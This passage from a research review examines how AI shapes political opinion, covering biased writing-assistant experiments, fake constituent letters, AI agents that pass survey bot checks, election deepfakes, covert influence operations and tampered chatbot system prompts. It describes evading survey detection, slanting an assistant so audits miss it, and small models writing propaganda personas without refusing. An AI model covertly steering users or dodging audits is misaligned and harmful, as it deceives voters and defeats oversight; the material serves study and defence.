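These people came from a website for paid surveys, and more than half worked in education or health care, so they don't represent the officials who advise ministers. Among those who worked in legislation and governance, 51% in Britain, 57% in the EU countries and 68% in the United States had used some kind of AI, but each figure is based on fewer than 100 people.

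The best evidence on journalists comes from interviews. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) describes how Norwegian newsrooms used AI during the 2025 parliamentary election. Several publish quizzes that match readers with parties. A quiz maker at the public broadcaster NRK used an internal system built on OpenAI's technology to find material in the party programmes. A journalist at the newspaper *Dagbladet* relied heavily on AI to find out where the parties stood. Another journalist would have preferred to do the work by hand but didn't have time. If the AI misdescribed a party and nobody noticed, readers would receive the mistake as the newsroom's own advice on how to vote.

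People can use AI without being influenced by it. A press officer, for example, can ask a chatbot to shorten a statement without changing any of the positions in it. According to a British government answer quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office*, officials who draft legislation mostly use AI to check and criticise their drafts, and a lead human drafter remains responsible. To find out whether AI changes what its users think, researchers have to give them a biased assistant and compare their views with those of people who were not given it.

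### Writing with a biased assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Its suggestions changed the opinions people expressed in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the views they gave in a survey afterwards.

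Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, people who received biased autocomplete suggestions moved towards the AI's position. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had more effect than ready-made arguments. They affected people of all political leanings.

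Participants did not realise that their opinions had shifted. Telling them about the AI's bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect (Neuroscience News, *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*). In Robison's experiments, by contrast, a hint about lobbyists made people less willing to follow their party. One possible reason for the difference is that people who accept a suggestion may treat the argument as their own, since they have in effect written it. But *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that researchers still don't understand in detail how an assistant's suggestions introduce new ideas into people's writing.

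Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, studied a task closer to a politician's work. They asked 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to imagine being mayors dividing a city's remaining funds among four services. Each person proposed a budget, got feedback from a chatbot, exchanged at least three messages with it and then set a final budget. Participants did not know that the chatbot might have a liberal or conservative bias. The table shows how much the average budget changed when the chatbot's bias went against the participant's party.

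| Service | Democrats with a conservative chatbot | Republicans with a liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 pp | +5.0 pp |
| Welfare | −2.7 pp | +3.4 pp |
| Public safety | +3.0 pp | −6.6 pp |
| Veterans | +5.5 pp | −1.8 pp |

People with a neutral chatbot also revised their budgets, so some of these changes would have happened without the bias. Compared with that group, Democrats clearly changed their funding for education and veterans, and Republicans for education and public safety. Participants who noticed the bias were influenced as much as those who didn't, but those who reported knowing more about AI were influenced slightly less.

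In a second task, people used the same chatbots to learn about obscure political topics. On the topics that liberals tend to support, even the supposedly neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans in the liberal direction. An AI assistant could therefore influence an office even if nobody meant to bias the assistant.

None of these experiments recruited politicians or officials. A real mayor knows last year's budget, has department heads who will object to a cut and must defend the result to voters. Participants playing mayor had none of this, so the same chatbot would probably change a real mayor's budget less. The results may apply better to minor questions that no one in the office has studied. The person using the chatbot may also be a junior assistant, whose view could change before the politician sees a draft.

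### How readers see the writer

AI can also change political debate without changing what its users believe. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to rate political proposals, list their reasons and write a paragraph explaining their view. An AI then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's own paragraph, and each participant edited it until it reflected their opinion. More than 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

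On a 0–100 scale, readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative. They also rated the writers 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. The writers said they would not want AI to make their views seem more extreme, yet they changed only 23% of the AI's paragraphs and preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases. This makes the assumption in Tsirtsis and colleagues' network model that users accept every edit look more realistic.

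Warning writers about the exaggeration did not make them edit more, and telling the AI to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce it. When the researchers had the AI produce several versions and picked the one likely to distort the writer's position least, the exaggeration fell by more than half. But writers then preferred the AI's paragraph only 49% of the time, down from 59%, so companies may have little reason to adopt the method.

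In June 2026, Röttger and colleagues tested how AI-assisted paragraphs affected readers' own opinions, using 7,996 new participants. These paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further than human-written ones did. The advantage came from paragraphs in which the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, which moved readers 2.9 points further. Paragraphs with little distortion had no significant advantage.

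A politician who writes with AI might therefore persuade voters slightly better but look more extreme to opponents. The effect may be smaller than in the experiment, since readers usually know a politician's party and past positions, and a politician has more reason to check the text. It may also depend on how a politician's office uses AI, since the average distortion was 10.5 points when the AI had only a rating to work from but 4.8 when it rewrote a full paragraph.

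### Persuading politicians directly

None of the experiments described here had an AI try to change the mind of a serving legislator, minister, senior official or editor. The British experiments used world champion debaters to persuade others, so the results don't show how easily an AI could persuade the debaters themselves.

Results from the general public support guesses in both directions about how easily AI could persuade politicians. Politicians have firm, public positions on their party's main issues, and people with strong views tend to be harder to persuade. But legislators also vote on many subjects they have never studied, and on those they may be as open to a good argument as anyone else, perhaps more so if it comes from an assistant they have found reliable. An assistant that an office already uses can also raise a point during ordinary work, without having to obtain a meeting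 as an outside lobbyist would. The eight-week experiment with a covert chatbot suggests that brief hints of this kind would have little effect, although an official who asked directly about a bill would get a longer answer.

Researchers could test whether advisers protect politicians from AI persuasion. To do this without deceiving a government, they could ask local councillors or former legislators to discuss an invented bill with an AI that argued for one side, and let half of them consult their usual advisers before deciding whether to support it. The difference between the two groups' decisions would show how much protection advisers provide.

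### Letters from invented constituents

Letters show legislators what voters care about, partly because writing one takes effort. Language models remove most of that effort. *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, a Brookings article by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, describes a 2020 field experiment. Students wrote letters taking left-wing and right-wing positions on six issues, such as gun control and taxes. The researchers gave these letters to GPT-3, an early language model, as examples for writing new ones. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 US state legislators.

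Overall, legislators replied to the AI's letters about 2 percentage points less often than to the students'. Reply rates were virtually identical on gun control and health, and about 4 points lower for the AI's letters on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. GPT-3 made some mistakes that revealed the letters were machine-written, such as having "Rebecca Johnson" describe herself as a single father. Newer models are much less likely to make such mistakes.

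The experiment shows that legislators' offices treated most of the AI's letters as credible, but it doesn't show that the letters changed anyone's position. A legislator can send a polite reply and forget the letter, or an assistant may send a reply that the legislator never sees. A flood of fake letters might also fail because legislators stop trusting letters in general. Kreps and Kriner expect officials to become more sceptical, which would protect them from fakes but also make them less likely to listen to real constituents.

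Language models could make fake public comments harder to detect. In 2017 the US communications regulator asked for comments on net neutrality, its rules requiring internet providers to treat all traffic alike. A campaign against the rules sent more than 8 million comments, and a student who supported the rules used a script to send 7 million. The fraud was easy to spot because only 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique, but a language model could have worded each one differently.

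### Survey answers from invented people

AI can also fake responses to the opinion polls that officials might turn to if they stop trusting letters. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that fills in online surveys. It takes on an invented identity, remembers its earlier answers and imitates human typing, including mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 checks designed to catch careless or automated respondents.

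Westwood then told the agent to favour one party without misreporting its invented party affiliation. Without this instruction, 38% of its answers backed the Republican candidate for president in 2028. The share was 97% when it was told to favour the Republicans and 1% when it was told to favour the Democrats. Westwood also examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead.

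The number is small because the race was close. If one candidate leads by 16 people in a poll of 1,600, 17 fake supporters put the other ahead. But if 960 of 1,600 people support a carbon tax and 640 oppose it, it would take 320 fake opponents to make the public look evenly divided, and they would then be a sixth of the poll. Fake respondents could more easily create a false impression of who is winning a close election than convince a government that a popular policy is unpopular.

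Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey is the easy part for an AI agent, which would also have to open an account with a survey company, build up a believable history and avoid the company's checks for coordinated behaviour. Westwood tested none of these other steps. One of the critics works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have a stake in the question, but their objection is sound.

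Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents on seven platforms using five tests that agents usually failed and people usually passed. One test hid an instruction in transparent text that only a machine would read, and another examined typing patterns. Of 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one test. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, not significantly different from the in-person rate, and 41% on MTurk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Some of those who failed may have been people pasting in answers. The Prolific result is reassuring for research on AI persuasion, since the budget experiment and the British writing experiments both recruited there.

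One agent escaped detection, but only because its designer knew the tests and could practise on them. It cost $6.23 to run, while a participant earned $1, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent would not be profitable. Someone who wanted to distort a poll would accept that loss. Running 52 fake respondents would cost about $324, plus the cost of creating accounts and getting them into the right survey.

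Polls that select people before contacting them are much safer. Westwood considers polls that start from random phone numbers or postal addresses probably immune, and *Public opinion trends in American society* describes the risk in face-to-face surveys as virtually nonexistent. A government could avoid most of the problem by relying on such polls for important decisions, though they cost more and appear less often.

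Politicians can misjudge the public without AI. IE University cites growing evidence that they are often wrong about what citizens want, and that American politicians tend to think the public is more conservative than it is. A fake poll might reinforce such a mistake, but a politician who trusts instinct over polls might ignore it. Because fake respondents can't vote, a politician misled by them could get an unexpected result at the next election.

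### What protects elites and what exposes them

Unlike most voters, politicians have staff who can check claims, specialists who know the subject, and rivals who gain by exposing mistakes. These protections are strongest on contested issues. If an AI assistant misstated the cost of a government's main tax bill, the opposition would probably find out, but it might miss a slanted summary of a technical amendment that few people read.

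Lack of time weakens these protections. Reader told PoliticsHome that he receives more than 500 emails a week. Another Labour MP, Charlotte Nichols, avoids AI in her work but thinks colleagues turn to it because their teams are too small to meet the public's expectations. Politicians have always relied on others to read for them, and a human aide can also be biased or careless. But if the aide uses AI to summarise a report and the politician reads only the summary, neither may notice what it leaves out. Human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, since the writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment approved most of the AI's paragraphs unchanged.

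It is also risky for many offices to rely on the same assistant, because its biases could push them all in the same direction. The British Parliament has tested Microsoft's Copilot with some MPs, and PoliticsHome reports that the civil service already uses it widely. Suppose that slanted summaries change the votes of 2% of 600 legislators. If their offices use many assistants with different biases, six legislators might move in each direction and the effects would cancel out. If they all use the same assistant, all 12 could move the same way, which would be enough to decide a close vote. The opposition's staff and the journalists covering the bill might also be using that assistant, and could miss whatever its summaries leave out.

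A shared tool is also easier to check, because one audit covers every office that uses it. Auditors would have to test it on the kinds of documents officials give it, not just ask for its opinions, because stated opinions were an unreliable guide to bias in Tsirtsis and colleagues' tests.

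## Records of elections, influence operations and altered chatbots

Politicians, governments and companies have already used AI to influence the public outside experiments, and journalists, fact-checkers and AI companies have recorded many of their attempts. These records can show that an attempt took place and sometimes how far it spread, but seldom whether it worked, because nobody knows what people would have believed or how they would have voted without it.

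Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake audio clip that implicated the pro-European candidate in electoral fraud went viral, and the pro-Russian candidate went on to win. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that distrust of institutions and existing sympathy for Russia probably explain why the clip spread and why the pro-Russian candidate won. The clip may still have changed some votes, but how many can't be determined from the record.

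### Elections in 2023 and 2024

Nearly half of the world's population had the chance to vote in 2023 or 2024, and many commentators predicted that AI would flood these elections with convincing fakes. Simon and Altay compiled the counts investigators made after the elections.

| Place | What investigators examined | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
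| Bangladesh | Content checked by professional fact-checkers | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| United States | Election misinformation logged by the News Literacy Project | about 6% |
| Meta's platforms worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation during elections | under 1% |

The Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of real people) in the British general election, and 11 in the French and EU elections combined. Much of the other AI use was open. Both main candidates in Argentina made AI memes that flattered themselves and mocked their opponent, and Indian parties used AI to translate their material into some of the country's languages.

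These figures count items rather than viewers, so one popular clip could matter more than a thousand obscure ones. They also leave out AI text that nobody recognised as such. Fact-checkers look for falsehoods, so their archives would not include a chatbot that persuaded people in private with accurate claims.

Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on these elections but not subtler ones. They argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, even poor data would probably have shown it, for example through a gap between polls and results. They also note that campaigns seldom used AI for persuasion in 2024, which limits the effect it could have had. But the limited use also makes 2024 weak evidence about what AI could do if campaigns used it heavily. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, likewise warn against taking that year's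 calm as a sign of stability.

The best-known American case was an attempt to reduce turnout rather than change opinions. Calvet-Bademunt reports that up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. Tuquero (2024) reports in *'Not the AI election'* that the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in such calls days later.

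A false belief that AI decides elections could itself do harm. If people think politicians are using AI to meddle with elections, they may stop trusting the results, even if such meddling is rare. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, considers this loss of trust more worrying than AI persuasion.

### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI much more in 2026 than in 2024. By late May, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 advertisements that campaigns had made or enhanced with AI, with $19.7 million spent on showing them (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*). By early September it had found 164, with just under $80 million spent (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*). The count reached 220 in October (Greenwood 2026, *Political Advertisers Have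 Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). The final spending figure in Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, is more than 3,000 times the amount for 2024, which implies that the 2024 total was about $60,000.

The researchers find these advertisements through news reports, AI disclaimers and their own search for artificial images, so they call their totals an undercount. They would probably miss an advertisement with an AI-written script and ordinary footage. Some of the growth in the totals may come from the researchers searching more closely. AI-made advertisements were a small part of campaign spending at first. The $19.7 million in May was about 1% of the nearly $2 billion that congressional and gubernatorial campaigns had spent by then.

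More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclaimer (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). Campaigns used AI almost exclusively to attack opponents (Washington Examiner, *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns*, 2026). One Republican group spent six figures on an ad campaign that showed a fake James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, wearing a dress and singing a parody of a show tune.

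Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from individual races. Javaid (2026) notes in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Talarico was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year and won. But the Kentucky congressman Thomas Massie lost his re-election bid after a deepfake attack, and The Washington Times (2026) wrote that the advertisement had partly worked. Neither result shows what effect the deepfakes had. Talarico might have won by more without them, and Massie's race had more advertising than any other in the history of the House.

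### Chatbots that text voters

A few campaigns tried something closer to the conversations in the experiments: they gave a language model approved material and let it answer voters by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) explains that these chatbots record what voters care about and in some cases try to change their minds. A human usually writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

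Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, sent chatbot messages to 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 of them, about 0.9%, responded, as Wisconsin Public Radio reported in *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

Marty Santalucia, a partner in the texting firm Vector Political, gave a higher figure in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, saying that 5% to 10% of people reply. But he also said that 2.5 million messages had led to between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 100 messages. Both statements could be true if each person received several messages. For example, if each person received five, the messages would have reached 500,000 people and about 5% would have replied.

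*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites CBS on a campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters responded, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 1,000 voters targeted, about 17 would have replied and two or three would have stayed that long. Even those voters may have exchanged few messages, because people can leave long gaps between texts. Santalucia gives the same range for people who exchange ten or more texts.

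In Chen and colleagues' experiment on college fees, a chatbot raised support by about 13 percentage points straight after the conversation. If the Wisconsin chatbot was as persuasive, 10,000 conversations would have gained about 1,300 votes, equal to just over 0.1% of the people it texted. The true number was probably lower, since many replies may have been brief and choosing a judge differs from rating a policy. Taylor won easily, so even 1,300 votes would not have changed the result.

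### What the midterm results can reveal

Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion is impressive in experiments but absent from the real world. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending on AI-made advertisements but lost heavily. If the advertisements had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

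This is good evidence against a large effect. If AI-made advertisements had moved the electorate by the roughly ten points that chatbots achieve in experiments, it would be hard to explain why the party that bought most of them did so badly. But it is weak evidence against a small effect. If the polls would have underestimated Democrats by 4.5 points without AI, and the advertisements won back half a point for Republicans, the error would be four points. It would also be four points if the advertisements had no effect and the polls underestimated Democrats by four points.

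AI-made advertisements were running by May. A voter they won over in June would have told pollsters so in October, so only persuasion that came too late for the polls could appear as a polling error.

The effects of AI also can't be separated from those of money in these results. In the two weeks to 11 October, Republican Senate candidates benefited from $267 million in advertising and Democrats from $196 million, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). Losing despite higher spending doesn't prove that AI-made advertisements don't work, since the same reasoning would apply to ordinary ones.

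Ordinary advertisements have small effects. Simon and Altay describe an experiment that showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months. The effects on turnout were small, and the researchers could detect them because the experiment was so large. Attack advertisements made with AI are the same kind of advertisement, so there was little reason to expect the midterm results to reveal their effect.

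The midterms were therefore mainly a test of AI-made advertisements. They are weaker evidence about persuasive conversations, because few voters had any with campaign chatbots. Tadepalli likewise thinks the main obstacle is getting people to listen. Campaigns could measure the effect of their chatbots much better by choosing at random which voters to text, then surveying texted and untexted voters after the election.

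### When voters ask the chatbot

A voter who asks a chatbot about an election is already giving it the attention that campaigns struggle to get. In a 2026 Pew survey, about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they used them to search for information (McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). That is roughly one adult in five, but most of these searches may have nothing to do with politics. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for political news and information, and 27% trusted it for that purpose. Both figures may have risen since.

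McQue reports that in the run-up to the midterms, chatbots got facts about voting wrong and recommended candidates. A wrong deadline can keep somebody from voting without changing their opinion, and will usually be a mistake rather than manipulation, whereas a recommendation could change whom they vote for. In the eight-week test of covert persuasion, the chatbot had few chances to raise its subject, but a voter who asks whom to support gives a chatbot that chance.

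Simon and Altay doubt that even a trusted AI companion would have much political influence. Barnes assumed that partners influence each other strongly because they spend so much time together. The research that Simon and Altay review suggests that couples agree on politics mainly because people choose partners who already share their views. Partners may grow slightly more alike over time, but there is little evidence that arguing causes this. This weakens Barnes's comparison but doesn't settle how much influence an AI would have, since couples may avoid political arguments that a chatbot could have every day.

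### Influence operations

An influence operation is an organised effort to shift opinion, usually while hiding who is behind it. Investigators often rate its spread on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020, before he became an investigator at OpenAI.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
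| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat its content |
| 5 | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people repeat it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

The scale measures how far an operation spreads, not whether people believe it. A post could reach category 5 because a celebrity ridiculed it. An operation usually reaches the top three categories when journalists, famous people or officials respond to it, so a covert campaign that starts with ordinary users often needs attention from these elites to become large.

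In May 2024, OpenAI began publishing reports on influence operations that used its models. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates impact from 1 to 6. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying.

An operation may not need to go viral, however. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that had used its model Claude to run more than 100 invented political personas for several clients. Claude wrote for these accounts and decided when each should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. No post went viral, but the service seemed designed to build lasting relationships rather than attract sudden attention. The Breakout Scale is less useful for judging such an operation.

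Support from one prominent person can help a fake account more than support from hundreds of other fake accounts. Media Confidential's *Fake Avatars Flooding Social Media* (2026) reports that *The New York Times* identified at least 304 AI-generated influencer accounts on TikTok that promoted pro-Trump messages in early 2026. President Trump reposted content from at least one of these accounts, whose avatar made false claims about California's governor. If the account belonged to an influence operation, his repost would probably have put the operation in category 5.

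Fake accounts have also appeared in the debate about AI policy. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of sockpuppets (accounts with false identities) that opposed American limits on chip exports and argued that Nvidia should be free to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that an anonymous account's stock phrases ever changed anyone's mind. That may be right, but it is an impression not based on measurement. The accounts might also have made their position look more popular to the officials who set the rules, as letters from invented constituents could.

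Exposed operations may be weaker than the ones nobody has found. If there were 50 clumsy operations and 50 careful ones, and investigators caught 80% of the clumsy ones and 20% of the careful ones, the published record would contain 40 clumsy operations and 10 careful ones, and readers would underestimate the threat. An AI company also sees mainly what happens on its own service, so a group can avoid the company's monitoring by running an open model on its own computers.

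This argument has a limit, because an operation that reaches millions of people gives investigators, journalists and rivals millions of chances to notice it. Undiscovered operations are therefore more likely to be small, or to target a few important people, than to have changed a whole country's views.

### Changing what a chatbot says

Someone can influence people by changing the answers of a chatbot they already consult, rather than by sending them messages. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to X users who had asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed within hours and shared screenshots. xAI said somebody had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system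 prompts and monitor the chatbot around the clock.

The change was easy to notice because the answers had nothing to do with the questions. In February 2025, users saw in Grok's visible reasoning that somebody had instructed it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. This earlier change was less obvious because it affected only questions on that subject. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. Neither case shows that anyone's opinion changed.

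People outside the company that runs a chatbot can try to influence the sources it uses. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that advised Democratic campaigns to state their candidates' positions on specific issues more clearly online, so that chatbots would pick them up. Chatbots often cited YouTube clips of old interviews, so an appearance that voters had forgotten could still shape an answer.

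Opponents can do the same. In *What Happened When Voters Used AI Search in the Texas Senate Primaries*, Gehrke found that right-leaning sites such as Fox News and the *Free Beacon* appeared regularly in AI search results about Jasmine Crockett, Talarico's rival for the Democratic nomination, but only about a third as often in results about Talarico. Gehrke did not find significantly fewer negative stories about Talarico, and suggests that right-wing sites had put less effort into getting those stories into AI search, or had less success. The comparison does not measure how voters reacted.

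A campaign that publishes its policies under its own name gives voters and chatbots information they can check, but putting material online for chatbots to repeat becomes manipulative when the publisher hides its identity. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported on a pro-Russian network called Pravda that had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network's sites had few human readers, and NewsGuard concluded that they were intended for AI systems. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false stories the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers.

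That figure comes from questions written about those false stories, so it does not mean that a third of ordinary political answers contain Russian propaganda. Seeding probably works best on obscure subjects, where a chatbot finds few other sources. A voter who asks about a presidential candidate's tax plan will get an answer based on much more material.

### Where the two routes meet

The leaders of a company that owns a widely used assistant are elites who can also reach each user individually. A party leader relies on the news to carry a message, and a campaign has to find people who will reply. The company doesn't have to plant any content, because users come to the assistant with their own questions.

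If 7% of an electorate of 100 million asked chatbots about politics, and half of those people used the same assistant, its owner could slant answers to 3.5 million voters. At the Wisconsin reply rate, a campaign would have to text about 385 million people to start as many conversations. If the slanted answers changed one vote in 100, that would be 35,000 votes. These figures are invented, and one in 100 could be far too high for people who already have firm views.

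Simon and Altay accept that an AI company might manipulate its own system, to please politicians or for its own political reasons. They expect that all but the subtlest attempts would be discovered and provoke a backlash. The Grok cases partly support this, since users exposed both changes. But one change made Grok mention South Africa in answers about baseball, which a company trying to avoid detection would not do, so the case is weak evidence that more careful manipulation would be discovered.

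An assistant's private answers are also harder to check than a broadcast. Anyone could watch Fox News and measure its slant, because every viewer saw the same programme, but an assistant can answer each person differently. If it favoured one candidate only when talking to undecided voters in a single state, auditors who asked neutral questions from ordinary test accounts could miss the bias. They would have to imitate those voters, including the past conversations that had shown the assistant they were undecided.

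## Capabilities and coordination each route would need

On both routes, the effect depends on several factors multiplied together, so one very small factor can keep it small even if the others are large. A chatbot that persuades one person in five changes little if hardly anyone talks to it. Similarly, a party leader with millions of followers is of no use to a manipulator who can't influence that leader.

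**Individual route:** people moved = population × share reached × effect on those reached × share of the effect that lasts − people whom rivals win back

**Elite route:** average number of people moved = chance of moving the leader × followers × effect on followers × share of the effect that lasts − people whom rivals win back

### An illustration with 10 million voters

Suppose somebody wants to raise support for one policy in a country with 10 million voters. The calculation below combines numbers from different countries and policies, so it is not a forecast. It counts people who change their view of the policy, and probably fewer would change their vote.

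The first method is to alter an AI assistant that 30% of voters use, so that it covertly argues for the policy. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, this raised support by 1 percentage point. Because this is an intent-to-treat effect, it applies to all 3 million users, so 30,000 people would move towards the policy. The study's 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true result could be anything from 48,000 people moved against the policy to 111,000 moved towards it.

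The second method is to text every voter from a chatbot that argues openly. If 1.7% reply and 15% of those stay for a real conversation, as in one American campaign, the chatbot reaches 25,500 people. A conversation of this kind about basic income shifted support by 21 points, and the same effect would shift about 5,400 of them. If only 14% of the effect remained some months later, as in the follow-up to the contests between AI and human persuaders, about 750 would still be persuaded.

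The third method is to get the leader of a party supported by 25% of voters to reverse position on an issue. If opinion among the party's supporters shifts 15 points towards the new position, as it did in Denmark, 375,000 people change their minds.

| Method | Calculation | People moved |
|---|---|---|
| Covertly altered assistant | 10 million × 30% × 1% | 30,000 |
| Overt text chatbot | 10 million × 1.7% × 15% × 21% | about 5,400 |
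| The same chatbot, months later | 5,400 × 14% | about 750 |
| Party reversal, if it happens | 10 million × 25% × 15% | 375,000 |

An attempt to influence the leader would, on average, match the covert assistant if it had an 8% chance of success (30,000 ÷ 375,000), and the text chatbot if it had a 1.4% chance.

These averages don't show the difference in risk. The attempt to influence the leader would usually achieve nothing, because it has only an 8% chance of success. But if 49% of voters support the policy and 51% oppose it, 100,000 people would have to switch to produce a tie. The attempt to influence the leader would still have an 8% chance of achieving that, whereas the covert assistant would fall well short unless its true effect were near the top of the confidence interval. Somebody who needs a large shift might therefore prefer to target the leader, even at poor odds.

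### Which assumptions matter most

| Changed assumption | People moved |
|---|---|
| 60% of voters use the covert assistant | 60,000 |
| The assistant argues openly, but only with the 5% of its users who ask about the policy | 31,500 |
| Everyone who replies to the text chatbot stays for a full conversation | 35,700 |
| The party's supporters follow by 5 points instead of 15 | 125,000 |
| They follow by 15 points, but a rival party's equally numerous voters move 10 points the other way | 125,000 |

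For the individual route, reach matters most. The text chatbot has 21 times as much effect on each person as the covert assistant, but the assistant reaches nearly 120 times as many people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues likewise note that the number of people who see a piece of digital content varies far more than its power to persuade each of them. In their own experiments, human persuaders within the same group differed little in persuasiveness, with a typical spread of only 0.7 points.

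How much reach an assistant gives its owner also depends on what people ask it. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms. About 0.5% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and in about one in 10,000 the user asked for a voting recommendation. Politics and social issues, broadly defined, came up in 5.75%. The share of users who raise politics at least once could be much larger. Even so, an assistant's 30% share of voters overstates how many its owner could influence on a given subject.

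The elite route's result depends most on the chance of persuading the leader, which nobody has measured. If that chance were 50%, the route would persuade an average of 187,500 people. If it were one in 1,000, the average would be 375, fewer than would remain persuaded by the text chatbot after several months. The evidence doesn't rule out either figure.

A 10-point fall in support among the other side's voters, like the one among left-wing voters in Denmark, would raise the chance of success needed to match the covert assistant from 8% to 24%. If support also rose by only 5 points among the leader's own supporters, the leader's reversal would leave the policy with 125,000 fewer supporters than before.

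A lasting effect matters less to somebody who needs support on a single day, such as referendum day. If a policy has to survive for years, the elite route could have an advantage, because a party can keep defending its new position.

### Does AI already have the skill?

AI is already persuasive enough for the individual route. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 48% of the people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

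Writing political messages does not require the largest models. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, ran four small models on ordinary computers and gave them eight invented personas, each with a political position, a style and a tone. The models answered 180 threads from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They replied to the opening post in one condition and to the comment the original poster had picked as most convincing in the other. None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal.

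Another AI model scored how well each reply fitted its persona, and the typical score was above 4 out of 5. The choice of persona made more difference than the choice of model. Answering an opposing argument made the personas more extreme. Depending on the model, 42% to 64% of the replies from far-left and far-right personas counted as extreme when they answered the opening post, compared with 69% to 85% when they answered the winning comment.

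These results show that small models can stay in character, but not that their replies would persuade anyone, because no person read them. The AI judge was also a version of one of the four models it was judging, although it gave that model the lowest scores for fidelity. The experiment didn't test whether the personas could open accounts, get past a platform's checks or attract readers. Olejnik concludes that fully automated production of influence content is within reach even for small groups. The experiment supports this for the writing but provides little evidence about the audience, which the calculation above suggests is the harder part.

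Since no company can close the account of someone who runs a model on their own computer, Olejnik argues that defenders should concentrate on detecting campaigns instead of restricting access to models.

### When AI models play the voters

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers test whether one AI model can persuade another. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models this way in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In one test, each model tried to reverse the attitude of an AI "voter", and any movement in the intended direction counted as success. The models succeeded 82% to 99% of the time. In a second test, they tried to manipulate a vote and succeeded 65% to 94% of the time.

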